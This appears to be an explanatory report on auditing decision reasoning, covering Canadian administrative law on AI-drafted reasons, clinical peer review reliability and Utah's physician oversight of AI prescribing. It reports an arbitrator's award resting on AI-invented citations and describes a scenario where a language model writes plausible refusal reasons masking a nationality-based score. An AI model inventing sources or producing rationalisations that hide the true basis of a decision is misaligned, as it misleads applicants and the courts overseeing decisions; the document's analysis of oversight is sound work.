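The authority gave Ms Tramp almost no reasons. Her case would be harder if the program had written two careful pages about kiosks, pavements and local planning law. *Vavilov and Generative AI*, by the law professor Robert Diab, considers such a decision. Diab argues that language models can now give reasons. In recent experiments, models given the parties' submissions and the relevant legal materials wrote persuasive reasons grounded in the law. Earlier writers had assumed that AI could not satisfy *Vavilov* because it could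 not give reasons and nobody could interpret its inner workings.

Diab concludes that an AI decision can be reasonable if its written reasons meet the standard for human ones. One objection is that the true basis of such a decision is a technical process, and the reasons are only a text that the process produced. Diab replies that *Vavilov* is about the strength of the stated reasons, regardless of how they came about. Daly, Kennedy and Mancini note in *Vavilov at 5*, the preface to the journal issue, that Diab attaches caveats to the conclusion.

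Diab's position has considerable support in ordinary practice. A judge who reviews a visa refusal does not know whether the officer reasoned from the file to the result or disliked the application at once and found reasons afterwards. But the experiments only partly support the position. They show that models can write reasons that readers find persuasive, but the forecasting studies found that readers often reward length and barely penalise overconfidence, and persuasive reasons may not be the ones that led to the result.

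Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that thinking about a case is a duty an official cannot delegate. Nevada planned to let an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, and expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each draft. If the referee carelessly signed a mistaken draft, the claimant might have trouble getting it corrected, because a court could not replace the referee's judgment with its own.

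Pasquale draws on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about land that a group of First Nations women considered sacred. A minister had to consider submissions about the land, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to know what the submissions said and "apply his own mind to the issues". Pasquale would hold officials who use AI to the same duty. He makes exceptions for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, and accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page file.

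Part of Pasquale's argument rests on the claim that a language model merely predicts the next word and has never felt the hardship a refusal can cause. That claim does not settle whether the model's reasons are good, and a model may identify a document that a tired referee has missed. Pasquale is more convincing about responsibility, because a claimant who loses benefits can reasonably expect an official to have understood the claim and to take responsibility for the result.

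A third view is that courts need no new standard for machines because existing law for human decision-makers is enough. Diab's conclusion leads toward this view, but beyond the quality of written reasons, existing law also has rules about who may decide, what they may take into account and whether they considered the file. Canadian judges have already applied several of these rules to decisions made with software.

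### An arbitrator's invented cases

Arbitrator Michel Jeanniot dismissed a Montreal care home's claim for about $1.2 million from a public health authority because the home had given notice too late. In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Quebec annulled his award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The award relied on an article that nobody could find, and on three court decisions and an arbitration ruling that did not exist. The care home filed exhibits showing that the court decisions' reference numbers belonged to unrelated cases.

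Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had chosen Jeanniot to decide, and the evidence suggested that Jeanniot had handed part of that task to an AI system and failed to check what it wrote. The invented sources were the only authorities behind Jeanniot's own legal analysis. Sheehan had no power to annul the award for a legal mistake or for being unreasonable, and he saw nothing contrary to public policy in the result, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement.

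The judgment supports making decision-makers write by quoting the Court of Appeal's observation that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. If a model writes the justification, the decision-maker may never encounter the difficulty that would have changed the result. Sheehan still allowed clerks, research assistants and translators to help, provided that the arbitrator stays responsible for the reasons. He also said that a minor use of AI might not justify annulling an award, and that a court reviewing a decision for reasonableness might uphold it despite such a fault.

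This case was unusually easy to prove because anyone could look up the fake citations, so Sheehan needed no expert witness. An arbitrator with a more accurate model could delegate just as much and leave no trace in the award. In *You Couldn't Make it Up*, published on Administrative Law Matters, Ottawa law professor Paul Daly suggests that where a decision shows signs of AI use, a court might override the secrecy of deliberations and ask for an account of how the decision-maker used the model, including the prompts. Daly welcomes AI-drafted reasons in principle, as long as the official actually makes the decision, and thinks they could be clearer than what officials write alone.

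### Canadian immigration refusals

In the arbitration case, the health authority cited rulings in which the Federal Court had accepted decisions made with Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use. Sheehan found that these rulings did not help the authority, because in each one the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. The immigration department describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays case information more conveniently, and denies that the tool assesses applications or uses AI to make decisions.

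Applicants have often suspected that software decided their cases. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an unsuccessful applicant argued that it had decided his. According to an extract from the ruling published by BC Injury Law, the judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge then asked only whether the decision was reasonable under *Vavilov*. Mondaq's *Aye Aye to AI* notes that the ruling does not settle how much human input a decision needs before it counts as human.

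In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicant won without answering that question. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the court declined to infer from the mention of Chinook that the officer had overlooked evidence. Officers are presumed to have considered everything in the file. But the court set aside the officer's refusal because the reasons did not respond adequately to the applicant's case, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. The same article warns that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gave the officer only a truncated view of the application.

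Applicants who allege that a machine made the decision have a harder task. They may have to show how the official used the tool, what data went into it and how much the tool influenced the result, according to Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI*. The government holds most of that information.

A column in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) describes a newer case, in which a biomedical researcher, Dr. Adé, received a refusal letter listing job duties that she had never performed or mentioned in her application. The department disclosed in the letter that it had used generative AI and said that an officer had verified the content. Her lawyer asked how any human could have read the description and thought it matched his client. Review under *Vavilov* works well for this kind of error because anyone can compare the letter with the application.

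Winning in court does not guarantee better reasoning in the next decision. An immigration lawyer told the radio station CJME that a court sent back a decision refusing an Afghan refugee because the officer had not looked at all the evidence. The lawyer said the second refusal repeated the first one's reasons word for word, including the mistake.

### Good reasons that decided nothing

Dr. Adé could expose the errors in her letter, but a refusal letter can also give accurate reasons that did not influence the decision. In a scenario Pasquale and Malgieri describe, an authority could use one program to score claims and, when nobody can explain the scores, ask a language model for a plausible rationale that imitates past rulings.

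Suppose an immigration office uses a program to score study permit applications and a language model to write refusals. The program gives an applicant a low score because of her nationality. The language model then writes a refusal that accurately describes her savings and study plan and answers each of her lawyer's arguments, and an officer signs it.

Under Diab's approach, a court would probably uphold the refusal, because the stated reasons are coherent and fit the file. But officials who have discretion can often defend either answer, so the applicant may have lost something even if those reasons justify the result. Another applicant with the same savings and plan but a different passport might receive a permit, with equally respectable stated reasons, and a judge who read only one of the two files would see nothing wrong.

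Pasquale's duty to think would help if the officer read the application before the draft and was willing to disagree with the draft. But the duty is hard to enforce. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials and doubted that they would work well, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify and even random checks cost money. Logs could show that an officer signed without opening the application, but not whether an officer who had it open for ten minutes really thought about it or only looked for support for the draft.

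Existing law would forbid the use of nationality here if it was irrelevant or discriminatory, which answers the third view in principle, but such use is hard to prove. In the US census case, documents revealed that the official reason was contrived, but a Canadian visa applicant starts without the logs and with a presumption against her. Courts developed that presumption for officers reading files, and it is harder to defend when the authority has a complete record of what its software did but does not produce it. The prompts that Daly wants courts to request could show that somebody had told the model to write a refusal before anyone had considered the study plan.

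The German rule that an authority may add only its true reasons addresses the problem most directly, but it works only if someone can find out what those reasons were. In this example, an auditor could make the comparison suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by changing the applicant's nationality, leaving the rest of the file alone and running the scoring program again. If the score rose, the auditor would know that nationality had affected it, even though the refusal letter never mentioned nationality.

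## How doctors review each other's decisions

Hospitals routinely ask doctors to read the records of other doctors' patients and judge the care, a practice known as *clinical peer review*. This review does not depend on a lawsuit, as a judge's review of an official's reasoning does. Like intelligence analysts, doctors have to act on incomplete evidence, and a patient may die after excellent treatment or recover after a serious mistake.

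Reviewers judge care as a whole, including examinations, drugs and conversations with relatives. But much of their review concerns reasoning, such as whether a doctor considered another diagnosis or took a worrying test result seriously. Researchers have also given the same records to several reviewers and measured how much they agree.

### From a death to a review

Hospitals in England have had to carry out mortality reviews since 2017, according to HQIP's *Landmark report shows hospitals learning from deaths to improve patient care* (2018). Since September 2024, under NHS England's *National Medical Examiner’s guidance for England and Wales*, a doctor called a medical examiner has also had to look at every death that a coroner does not investigate. The examiner comes from outside the team that treated the patient and refers cases that need closer review. Examiners in England and Wales flagged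 36,302 deaths for further review in 2025, according to NHS England's *National Medical Examiner’s report for 2025*. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that examiners refer 7–8% of deaths in general hospitals for a review of the case record.

Other programmes choose cases differently. *The German Quality Network Sepsis* describes a scheme in which outside doctors examine deaths among patients whose predicted risk of dying was low. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024), a British hospital worried about a service or a particular doctor can pay for an outside review. The College suggests, for example, sending ten randomly selected cases with five that have caused concern. The random cases help reviewers see whether the other five are typical.

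Reviewers should know the work they are judging. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Review by Peers* (2010) defines a peer as a practitioner with relevant experience in a similar setting, so a specialist from a large city hospital may be a poor judge of work at a rural clinic. The College tries to find specialists from hospitals of a similar size and asks them to declare conflicts of interest.

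Reviewers read the patient's notes, drug charts and scans, and the minutes of meetings where staff discussed the case. Sometimes they also interview the staff, the patient or relatives. They compare the care with the guidelines in force at the time, which gives doctors some of the protection that US agencies get from the administrative record.

Where possible, at least two of the College's reviewers grade each case independently, then meet to agree on the grades. The hospital can correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot challenge its conclusions. Reviewers may recommend changes to a service, retraining for a doctor, or advice from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors. The College cannot force a hospital to act. Reviewing a single case costs at least £11,000 plus tax and reviewers' fees, so no hospital could buy a review for every doubtful decision.

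### Checklists, judgement and structure

Reviewers use three methods:

- **Explicit review:** the reviewer checks the record against fixed criteria and marks each one as met or not met.
- **Implicit review:** an expert reads the record and judges the care from knowledge and experience.
- **Structured implicit review:** an expert still makes the judgements, but does so under set headings, usually with a score for each.

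Explicit review checks criteria such as whether a consultant saw the patient within 14 hours of admission. Anyone who can find the two times in the notes can check this, so explicit review is a kind of compliance audit. Implicit review comes closer to a reasoning audit, because another doctor has to judge whether the consultant then chose a sensible treatment.

*A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) describes a long English project that used both. In its development stage, doctors, nurses and audit staff reviewed nearly 700 sets of notes from nine hospitals, and several people read the same notes.

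| What reviewers scored | Who was compared | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit criteria | reviewers from the same staff group | 0.61–0.88 |
| Overall quality, by judgement | reviewers from the same staff group | 0.46–0.52 |
| Overall quality, by judgement | reviewers from different staff groups | 0.24–0.43 |

Reviewers agreed more when they used the checklist, but it covered narrower questions. When the project moved on to 20 hospitals, nearly all of them scored well on the checklist's explicit criteria, while the judgement scores varied more between hospitals. An organisation that chose its method by reliability alone would choose the checklist, even though it revealed fewer differences in care.

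### A structured judgement form

English hospitals mostly use a form of structured implicit review called *structured judgement review*. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *Mortality Structured Judgement Review (SJR) Proforma* is one hospital's version. The reviewer describes each phase of care in a few lines and scores it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Phase | Examples of the yes-or-no questions beside it |
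|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Did a consultant see the patient within 14 hours? |
| Ongoing care | Did the patient fall, catch an infection in hospital, or get worse without anyone acting? |
| Care during a procedure | none |
| Care around an operation | none |
| End-of-life care | Did staff talk to the family and follow the patient's wishes? |
| Overall care | Was there a better than even chance of avoiding the death? |

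The reviewer also lists problems by type, such as diagnosis, medication or monitoring, and notes whether each one led to harm. If the overall score is below 3, or a problem caused or probably caused harm, a senior clinician does a second review. Other cases may go to a meeting where staff discuss what they can learn.

A completed review in the English project shows how the phases help. The patient had chronic lung disease, and the scale ran from 1 to 6:

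- **Admission, 4:** the doctors took a good history but did not rule out a blood clot in the lung or heart failure, although the patient had risk factors for both.
- **Initial management, 4:** they gave the right drugs, but nobody recorded the result of the chest X-ray.
- **Later management, 2:** the team thought he was improving and considered sending him home early, although his blood tests were not improving. They put his breathlessness down to anxiety, and he gradually got worse.
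- **Overall, 3:** the reviewer thought that staff should have considered intensive care and stepped up treatment sooner.

In the later phase, the team made a clear reasoning error by preferring an explanation that the blood tests contradicted. A reader could not have located that error from an overall score of 3. Hutchinson and colleagues add that the comments might have justified a 2. They also warn against averaging scores across phases, since in another case care was excellent until moments before the patient died.

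Their main study tested whether doctors could write comments that supported their scores. Forty doctors reviewed 1,566 patients with lung disease or heart failure, and the researchers analysed the comments on the 119 who died. About 83% of the comments that judged care did so explicitly, as when one reviewer called a drug dose "pitiful" instead of only noting its size. Cases with the lowest score had about four negative comments for every positive one, and cases with the highest had 21 positive comments for every negative one. But the same doctor wrote both the comments and the scores for each patient, so the match shows only that reviewers were consistent with themselves. A second doctor might have written different comments and given a score that matched them equally well.

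### How often reviewers agree

*Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), a study in the medical journal JAMA, covers 313 frail older people at eight sites in a US care programme. Specialist doctors and nurse practitioners reviewed their charts, and two reviewers read each of 180 charts. The reviewers judged *process* (how well staff managed the patient) and *outcomes* (how the patient fared), for care overall and for eight conditions such as arthritis. Five outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but no process measure did.

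Reviewers had trouble telling well-managed cases from badly managed ones. Some were consistently harsher than others, and doctors and nurse practitioners differed systematically. The study recommends using more structured forms, correcting for harsh or lenient reviewers, averaging several scores, and putting more emphasis on outcomes. Emphasizing outcomes would make the ratings more consistent but would not help an auditor of reasoning.

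Reliability also depends on the illness. In *Profiling Quality of Care* (Hofer, Asch and colleagues, 2004), 12 reviewers made 496 reviews of 70 patient records from the US Veterans Affairs health service. Each review used a structured form and covered a year of care. The last column of the table applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the study's results.

| Condition | ICC for one reviewer | Reviewers needed to reach 0.75 |
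|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and high blood pressure | 0.46 | 4 |
| Chronic lung disease and short-term illnesses | 0.16–0.26 | 9 to 16 |

Researchers know a great deal about how to treat diabetes and high blood pressure, and less about the other conditions. Hofer and colleagues found that the ICC was higher for those two conditions because reviewers could distinguish larger real differences in quality between patients, not because reviewers made smaller errors. Suppose the variance due to reviewers' errors is 1 for both groups of illnesses. If real quality has a variance of 0.85, the ICC is 0.85/1.85, or 0.46. If it has a variance of only 0.25, the ICC is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

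This makes difficult decisions hard to audit. When the evidence clearly favours one treatment, an explicit checklist can cover much of the review. Organisations most need expert judgement when no clear rule exists, but a single expert's rating is least reliable in those cases.

The study closest to a reasoning audit concerns German disability pensions, for which doctors write reports on whether an applicant can still work. Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2019), in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, asked other doctors to check whether the argument in each report led from the medical history and findings to the conclusion. Reviewers could rate the argument as having no gaps, gaps they could bridge themselves, or gaps they could not bridge. Judges who review US agencies make a similar distinction.

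After two days of training, 19 doctors reviewed the same 20 reports. Their agreement on gaps in the argument was 0.39 on Kendall's W, a measure that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Their agreement was almost 0.9 on whether the report used the standard cover and back pages. Strahl and colleagues point out that 0.39 is comparable with the results of earlier peer-review studies.

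Kendall's W can be low even when reviewers usually agree. When they judged whether reports followed accepted medical knowledge, they chose the same grade 89% of the time, but W was only 0.27. Almost all the reports were probably sound on this point, which left few real differences to detect. An auditor who reports only the percentage of matching grades can make a rating look much more informative than it is.

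### When two reviewers talk it over

Reviewers usually address disagreement by discussing it. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care advises hospitals to let reviewers discuss their assessments before finalising them, and the Royal College of Physicians holds a "confirm and challenge" discussion of each phase. US intelligence evaluators also agree on joint ratings. Hutchinson and colleagues doubt that a second reviewer always improves a review, and cite a 2000 experiment by Hofer and colleagues.

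In that experiment, 13 physicians made 741 reviews of 95 hospital records. The patients had suffered serious harm linked to abnormal laboratory results, such as dangerous potassium levels or kidney failure. Each physician judged how far medical care had caused the harm and how good the care had been. The physicians then met in pairs, cleared up factual misunderstandings, discussed their differences and rated the record again.

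| Rating | Reviewers compared | ICC before discussion | ICC after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of care | members of the same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care | members of different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whether care caused the harm | members of the same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the harm | members of different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Discussion can bring two doctors into agreement while the patient's rating still depends on which pair reviewed the record. Suppose Dr A rates a patient's care 2 and Dr B rates it 4, and Dr A persuades Dr B to accept 2. Two other doctors reviewing the same record also start at 2 and 4, but they settle on 4. Without discussion, the average would have been 3 for both pairs. A hospital that compared ratings only within each pair would conclude that discussion worked very well, because both pairs ended in perfect agreement.

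The experiment's figures support averaging. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two quality ratings from physicians in different pairs would have a reliability of about 0.25 without any discussion, compared with an estimated 0.22 for the average of ratings from two physicians who had discussed the case. Even before discussing a record, physicians in the same pair agreed more than those in different pairs, which suggests that people who work together gradually adopt each other's standards.

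Discussion can still be useful, for example when one reviewer has missed a blood test. But an organisation should record both scores before the reviewers talk. Otherwise it cannot tell whether someone who changed a score was correcting a mistake or just giving in to the other reviewer, and it loses the best evidence of how uncertain the verdict is.

*Calibration* is meant to give all reviewers a shared standard before they judge anyone, whereas discussing a live case settles only that case. Reviewers rate the same practice cases and compare their ratings, so a lenient reviewer can find out in time. Hutchinson and colleagues gave all their reviewers a day of training, which ended with everyone judging the same set of notes and discussing the results.

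The evidence for calibration is more promising than the evidence for discussion, but it is limited. The students in the Melbourne project's first study agreed more after practising together, but the study used only ten reports, so the gain could have been due to chance. Strahl and colleagues trained their doctors against an expert panel's ratings, and agreement still reached only 0.39. They had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether agreement would have been worse without the training. Calibration could also repeat the problem with the pairs on a larger scale if each hospital trains its reviewers separately and develops its own idea of good care.

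### The same care with a different ending

Reviewers usually know what happened to the patient. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested how much this knowledge affects their judgments. They collected 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong, some with temporary injuries and some with permanent ones. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the injury. They mixed the original and altered cases into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study.

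The reviewing anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a permanent injury replaced a temporary one, and rose by 28 points when a temporary injury replaced a permanent one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The care was the same in both versions of each case, so the changes came from the reviewers.

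Baron and Hershey (1988) had people judge medical decisions and gambles, and made clear that they had all the information available to the decision-maker. People still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. This weakens the defense that a harsher verdict is justified because a terrible outcome is evidence of a mistake the record omits, although that argument can be reasonable when a real file is incomplete. Participants who were asked said they should not take outcomes into account, but they did so anyway, which suggests that warning reviewers will not be enough.

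Caplan and colleagues compared two bad outcomes, so they could not show how reviewers would judge a case without knowing its outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues added that comparison in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024). They gave 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners four short cases, each with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. The table shows how many rated the care as adequate in the three cases where the outcome affected the ratings.

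| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal case, doctors who did not know the outcome rated about as generously as those who knew it was good, so knowing of a bad outcome lowered the ratings. In the chest case, doctors who did not know the outcome rated almost as harshly as those who knew it was bad, and knowing of a good outcome raised the ratings. A review system that examines only bad outcomes would correct neither error, because it would treat some unlucky doctors unfairly and never review the lucky ones.

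Knowing the outcome also made it seem more predictable. This effect, called *hindsight bias*, can make an ordinary decision look reckless. Doctors who learned that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who weren't told the outcome.

The fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed no outcome bias. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the St Emlyn's medical blog, describes another experiment with mixed results, in which Banham-Hall and Stevens had 93 clinicians score the care in three cases from 1 to 5. The clinicians scored the care of a patient with a swollen leg as poor if he died the next day and good if he recovered. They also judged a headache case more harshly after a death, but not a chest-pain case. Senior doctors were as biased as junior ones.

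These experiments used short written cases, and reviewers who have the full record may behave differently. In the English project, reviewers knew who had died, yet they judged care less than satisfactory for 18% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived. The similar rates are reassuring, but they do not refute the experiments, because nobody knows whether the two groups received equally good care.

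### Hiding the outcome

The obvious remedy is to keep the outcome from the reviewer, as AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, recommends. Some researchers already do this. According to *Appendix 16 HiSLAC case record review data collection form*, the project team in a study of hospital admissions recorded whether the patient died or survived but did not show this to reviewers.

Ordinary hospital reviews make it difficult to judge care without knowing the outcome. Anyone who receives a file for a mortality review knows that the patient died. The Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust form has fields for the date and cause of death before the first score, and a reviewer has to read about the patient's last days to judge the end-of-life care. A hospital could release the record in stages and have reviewers score the admission before they see what came next, but this would take more work.

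Some scales also reintroduce the outcome. On the six-point scale in the English project, a score of 1 means a significant failure that harmed or could have harmed the patient, while scores of 2 and 3 are for significant failures without that potential. Considering risk makes sense because a dangerous mistake is worse than a trivial one, but a reviewer who knows that the patient died will find it easier to imagine how a failure could have been dangerous.

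Hiding the outcome also prevents reviewers from answering some questions, such as whether a death was avoidable, because they need to know how it happened. A hospital can ask one reviewer to judge the decisions without knowing the outcome and another to investigate the death, as long as it keeps their verdicts separate.

Choosing cases without regard to outcome avoids part of the problem. Plaum and colleagues favour reviewing care that went well too. If reviewers know that a batch contains both survivors and deaths, they can't infer from a case's selection whether the patient died. But mixing cases does not make reviewers agree. In the experiment by Banham-Hall and Stevens, each of the three cases received every score from very poor to excellent.

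### Confidentiality, blame and learning

Doctors may not speak openly about a mistake if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The Royal College of Physicians therefore replaces patients' names with codes, does not attribute comments to the people it interviews, and normally leaves publication to the hospital. But a doctor whose work is under review will eventually have a right to see the whole report, and the College can tell a regulator about a serious danger that the hospital ignores.

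Secrecy can also protect a bad review. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (2022) notes anecdotal concerns that Veterans Affairs hospitals use peer review to punish staff and let outcomes determine the findings. Reviewers there can conclude that "most experienced and competent clinicians" would have managed the case differently, or only that they may have. A reviewer with a grudge could choose the harsher wording, and if honest reviewers often disagree by two points, nobody could tell from one low score that the reviewer acted out of malice.

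Several rules make misuse harder. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care excludes reviewers who could gain financially or professionally from the result, such as a rival for the same post. In the College's reviews of individual doctors, the doctor receives the documents, has at least an hour to answer questions, may bring a colleague or lawyer, and can correct factual errors. Random selection would also help prevent misuse, as it would for intelligence reports.

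Defenders of peer review argue that its main purpose is to help doctors learn, and that it need not be as precise as a verdict. *Characteristics of the Quality Improvement Content of Cardiac Catheterization Peer Reviews* supports part of this argument. It reports that Veterans Affairs reviewers examining complications from heart procedures often found something to improve even when the care had met the required standard. A specific comment can also be useful when its score is unreliable. If a reviewer writes that nobody recorded the result of an X-ray, colleagues can check the notes and change their routine without agreeing on whether the care deserved a 2 or a 3.

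But there is little evidence that doctors learn from these reviews. The Australian guide found little proof that peer review improves practice, and *Beyond Compliance*, a more recent paper, describes the evidence as mixed. *The German Quality Network Sepsis* reports that earlier reviews by outside doctors were associated with fewer deaths from heart failure and pneumonia, though an association cannot show that the reviews prevented deaths. Colleagues may also learn to avoid a good treatment if reviewers wrongly blame a doctor for using it.

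A review meant for learning may also fail to satisfy people who want answers. Viggers (2026) explains in *Newsletter guidance for healthcare providers on PSIRF and inquests* that England's framework for investigating safety incidents deliberately avoids assigning blame or identifying a cause of death, while a coroner has to establish how the person died. The law firm DAC Beachcroft's *Future Death Reports 2026* (2026) describes coroners' complaints that some hospital investigations missed problems and left families without answers. In other cases, investigators found the problem and recommended a remedy, but the hospital did not carry it out.

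## How doctors review AI prescribing and diagnosis

Doctors in Utah have begun to review prescribing decisions made by AI systems. The state allows a few companies' systems to issue prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed clinician. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its licensing division sign an agreement with each company that suspends certain state rules for a limited time. In return, physicians must check the system's work, at first in every case and later in a sample.

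### Refills and acne treatments

The earliest pilot covers prescription refills. Doctronic, which offers medical advice through a chatbot, signed the pilot's terms with Utah in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*). The company's system may renew clinicians' existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

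A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the label, looks up the latest prescription in a national database, and asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

Nolla Health's system goes further by choosing a first treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults with acne submit facial images and answer set questions, and the system picks from a short list of preapproved creams and gels. It cannot order pills or treat severe acne. The pilot runs until October 2027.

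| Physician review | Doctronic: refills | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the prescription goes out | first 250 patients | first 100 patients |
| Every case, afterwards | next 1,000 patients | second stage, covering 500 patients |
| A sample, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | a weekly sample |

The state later tightened Doctronic's first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. Under the old rule, 250 prescriptions spread over nearly 200 medicines could have left some drugs with one review or none. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

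The state describes a stricter review process for pilots like Nolla's than the news report does. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply to advance only after the system and the physicians have agreed in at least 95% of cases, and the system has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a fact about the patient, such as pregnancy or being under 18, that requires the system to refuse or hand the case to a human.

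In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the refill pilot in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, and complained about how late it had learned of the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). At that point, six months after the agreement was signed, physicians were still approving every renewal before it went out.

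The state can end any of these agreements at any time and for any reason. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. A system that misses a benchmark stays in its current stage. Doctronic's agreement, however, doesn't define an error or set an error rate at which the pilot must stop.

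### Agreeing with the prescription

In Doctronic's first two stages, physicians assess whether each renewal was appropriate, how accurately the system took the medication history, how well it checked for drug interactions, and the "quality of symptom assessment and clinical reasoning". This is close to a reasoning audit, but the agreement gives physicians no scale for rating the reasoning, and none of its benchmarks depends on such a rating. The main clinical benchmark is *concordance*, the share of cases in which the physician and the system agree.

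Suppose a patient asks to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can be dangerous for people with certain kidney problems. The system mistakes a six-year-old kidney test for a recent one and approves the renewal. The physician finds last month's test, which is normal, and approves the renewal too. The case counts as agreement, although the same mistake could harm another patient. A physician who read the system's notes closely would catch the mistake, but the concordance rate would change only if the physician also rejected the prescription.

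Doctronic compared its own AI system with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. So in at least 91 cases, the system and the clinician chose compatible treatments for different leading diagnoses. That may be harmless when both diagnoses are mild viral illnesses that call for rest, but a patient with the wrong diagnosis may watch for the wrong warning signs.

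When experts reviewed the cases where the system and the clinicians disagreed on the diagnosis, they judged that the system had performed better in 36.1% of them. These cases still lower the system's concordance rate.

High agreement is also easy to reach when almost every answer is yes. If physicians would approve 97% of refill requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and be wrong about every patient who should have seen a doctor. Doctronic must report agreement separately for approvals and refusals. This helps because a program that never refused would have no refusals to report. Nolla said at its launch that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often two clinicians agree when they choose from the same short list.

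The record limits what a reviewer can find. Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make the log available for review, so a physician can check whether the system asked about side effects. But the log cannot include measurements that nobody took. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's health record, and compares this with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. If clinicians often renew without the full record, the system may be no worse than ordinary practice. Even so, a reviewer who sees only what the system saw cannot discover a diagnosis the patient forgot to mention.

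Every prescription in these pilots carries a physician's name, but that doesn't prove a physician reviewed it, because physicians can approve refills either individually or through a protocol set in advance for the system. A draft law that Utah published in November 2026 distinguishes between these two kinds of approval. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample a week later would not qualify. The draft has one class for "directive" systems, which act before a clinician's review but follow an approved written protocol, and another for "integrated autonomous" systems, which diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. A system in the later stages of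 these pilots could fall into either class, depending on whether it works under such a protocol. The definition specifies what a clinician must review and when, but a clinician could meet those two requirements while agreeing with the prescription for a different reason than the system's.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose physicians check 100 prescriptions and find nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes produce 100 good prescriptions in a row. If *p* is the chance of an error in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

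$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean cases the upper limit is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. Doctronic needs 250 reviews for each group of medicines, which would give an upper limit of 1.2% if all were clean.

These limits are reassuring for a common, mild mistake, such as recommending a cream that irritates the skin, but much less so for a rare, serious one. If a system seriously harms one patient in 2,000, there is a 78% chance that 500 reviews will include no such case. If 100,000 people then use the system, it will seriously harm about 50 of them. Physicians would need to review 6,000 cases without finding any serious harm to bring the upper limit down to one in 2,000.

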